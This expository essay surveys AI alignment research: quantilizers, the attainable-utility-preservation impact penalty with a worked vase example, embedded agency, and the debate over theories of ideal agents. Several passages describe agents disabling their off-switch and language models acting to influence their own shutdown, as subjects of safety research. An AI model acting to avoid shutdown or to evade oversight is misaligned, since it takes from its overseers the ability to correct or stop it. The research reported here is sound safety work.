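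A system designed to accept any plan that is good enough can still choose an extreme one. If it is required to have a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible. The system would carry out that plan because it meets the requirement.

Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts with a distribution of fairly safe actions and picks at random from the best 1%. If the judge mistakenly ranks ten bad plans highest out of 100,000, a quantilizer picks from the top 1,000 and chooses a bad one only 1% of the time. Picking from the top 1% makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was in the original distribution.

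A quantilizer needs a ranking of actions, but it isn't an expected-utility maximizer, because it usually doesn't choose the top-ranked action. The main difficulty is finding a distribution that is safe to sample from and still contains good enough plans. Language models are a candidate that wasn't available in 2016, since they can generate many plans resembling what people would write. Whether those plans are safe enough depends on the task. If one plan in a hundred is catastrophic, sampling from the top 1% has no useful safety guarantee, because every plan in that 1% could be catastrophic.

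### Low impact

The agenda's domesticity problem is how to give an agent a safe incentive to have a low impact. Soares and Fallenstein explain that low impact is hard to specify. An agent can't avoid changing the physical world, because its own memory is physical. Telling it to use only its own hardware isn't enough either. In a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, a genetic algorithm designing an oscillator produced a circuit that used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

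The 2016 agenda adds the difficulty of distinguishing side effects from intended effects. If a system builds a house for a homeless family, tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials would be a side effect, but the family's better life is the purpose. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed comparing a few features of the world with what they would have been if the system had done nothing. A system penalized for every difference might build the house and then keep the family out to avoid changing their lives. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting whatever follows causally from achieving the goal, but this would also exempt the later collapse of a badly built house.

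Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. They call the method attainable utility preservation. The designer picks a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

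$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|.$$

The agent maximizes its ordinary reward minus a scaled version of the penalty:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose a robot can cross a room by walking through a vase, which earns 1, or around it, which earns 0.9. After doing nothing, it could get 10 on each of three auxiliary goals: displaying the vase, keeping the floor clean and charging the battery. Breaking the vase changes these scores to 0, 7 and 10, a penalty of 13. The longer walk changes them to 10, 10 and 9, a penalty of 1. If $\lambda = 1$, breaking the vase is worth $1 - 13/30 \approx 0.57$ and walking around it is worth $0.9 - 1/30 \approx 0.87$.

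In small simulated grids, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated auxiliary rewards could be enough to discourage side effects, without anyone having to tell the robot that vases matter. They take this as evidence that actions that make one goal harder to achieve tend to do the same to many others, probably including the one the designers intended.

The penalty also counts gains in ability, because an agent about to be switched off can greatly increase what it can achieve later by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would ignore this. But comparing one step at a time can miss most of the gain. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each later step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, which is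 worth 249. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. The version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test for this reason. Turner and colleagues suggest making the comparison after several further steps of doing nothing, when the agent would still be running if it had disabled the switch and would be off if it had not.

The agent's behavior also depends on $\lambda$. In these grids, reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty is then exactly 1, and the agent gets $1 - \lambda$ for finishing the task. That is 0.33 when $\lambda = 0.67$, but it is negative for any $\lambda$ above 1, so the agent never finishes. As with the payoff for shutting down, the designer has to choose how much weight to give caution relative to the task.

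The problem of low impact can be stated without a utility function, since any system can break a vase by accident. It is more serious for a maximizer, which will sacrifice anything its objective leaves out for even a tiny gain. Attainable utility preservation, a method for penalizing side effects, needs a numerical reward to subtract the penalty from, an action that counts as doing nothing, and a value estimate for each auxiliary goal. The agent uses the auxiliary goals only to measure its impact and never pursues them.

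A language model has no such estimates, so *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces them with arbitrary scores, which can come from smaller models that evaluate each proposed action.

### An agent made of parts

*Embedded Agency*, a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, returns to the problems that the 2016 agenda left out and derives them all from the fact that the agent is part of its world. The agent can't treat the world as a function that takes its action as input and returns a result. Its models have to fit inside the world they describe. It is also made of parts, which can be modified and can work against each other.

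Decision theory and world-models still have their own chapters. Vingean reflection becomes part of "robust delegation", along with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it.

Demski and Garrabrant still describe an agent that has to "optimize" its environment, and a utility function is the usual way to specify what it optimizes for. But none of the three difficulties comes from assigning numbers to outcomes. An agent whose only goal was to keep a dam from overflowing would face all of them. The third difficulty also makes a single utility function less plausible, because an agent whose parts have conflicting goals may resemble the committee whose members each have a veto, which no single utility function describes.

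### Whether theory about ideal agents helps

Soares and Fallenstein defend starting with theory by analogy with chess, where Shannon's ideal player clarified what practical programs should approximate. They admit that application came first in many fields, but think the order matters when mistakes can cost lives. A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced capabilities existed. In the reader's experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

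People who defend the research differ in what they expect from it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments for doing it.

| Argument | What the research has to provide | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight relevant to safety | It may advance capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion | A clearer understanding of minds and agency | Other research also provides this, and an imprecise theory may be too remote from practice |
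| Precise specification | A theory good enough to build at least one aligned agent from the ground up | No such theory exists, or it would be too costly to use |
| Prediction | A theory that roughly predicts what any given agent will do | The same |

The first argument is only that the research has some value. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has defended the research this way, but he has also cited the risk of advancing capabilities as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory. The other three arguments are that alignment is hopeless without the research. Yudkowsky compares working without the understanding it is meant to provide to planning a trip to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus.

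Rohin Shah, who also criticized the coherence argument, expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to build further levels of theory or engineering on. Paul Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be messy. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out in 2017 that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are very close to this kind of research but don't seem to have been applicable to real systems. He also thought its descriptions might be too demanding for any practical system to use.

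These objections don't count equally against every argument. Evidence that trained models are unlike utility maximizers does the most damage to the prediction argument if the theory in question is about utility maximizers, but it needn't be. John Wentworth, who defends this argument, compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict things they could calculate from quantum mechanics only in principle. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about shared concepts, for example, doesn't assume that anyone maximizes anything.

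Supporters of precise specification hope to build a different kind of system from today's models, so their approach doesn't require those models to resemble ideal agents. But the theory has to be ready in time. It isn't ready yet, and developers have produced today's most capable systems by training them.

Recent work hasn't settled how useful theories of ideal agents are. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter were still studying versions of AIXI, and they described the original as intended to be a formal gold standard for general intelligence. The same year, Meulemans and colleagues defended their idealized agents as a model of current agents. But if the failures of advanced systems mostly resemble accidents, as Hägele and colleagues predicted in 2026, a theory of ideal goal pursuit will be less useful for predicting those failures.

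The deconfusion argument has the best support, because some theory about ideal agents has led to methods that researchers could test on trained agents. Thornley's theorems about shutdown led to a rule for choosing between actions and then to a training reward, which Cullen and colleagues used on neural networks. This work built up more levels of theory and engineering than Shah's objection would lead one to expect. But the result was less precise than the theory, since the trained language models still sometimes gave something up to influence their own shutdown, which the rule forbids.
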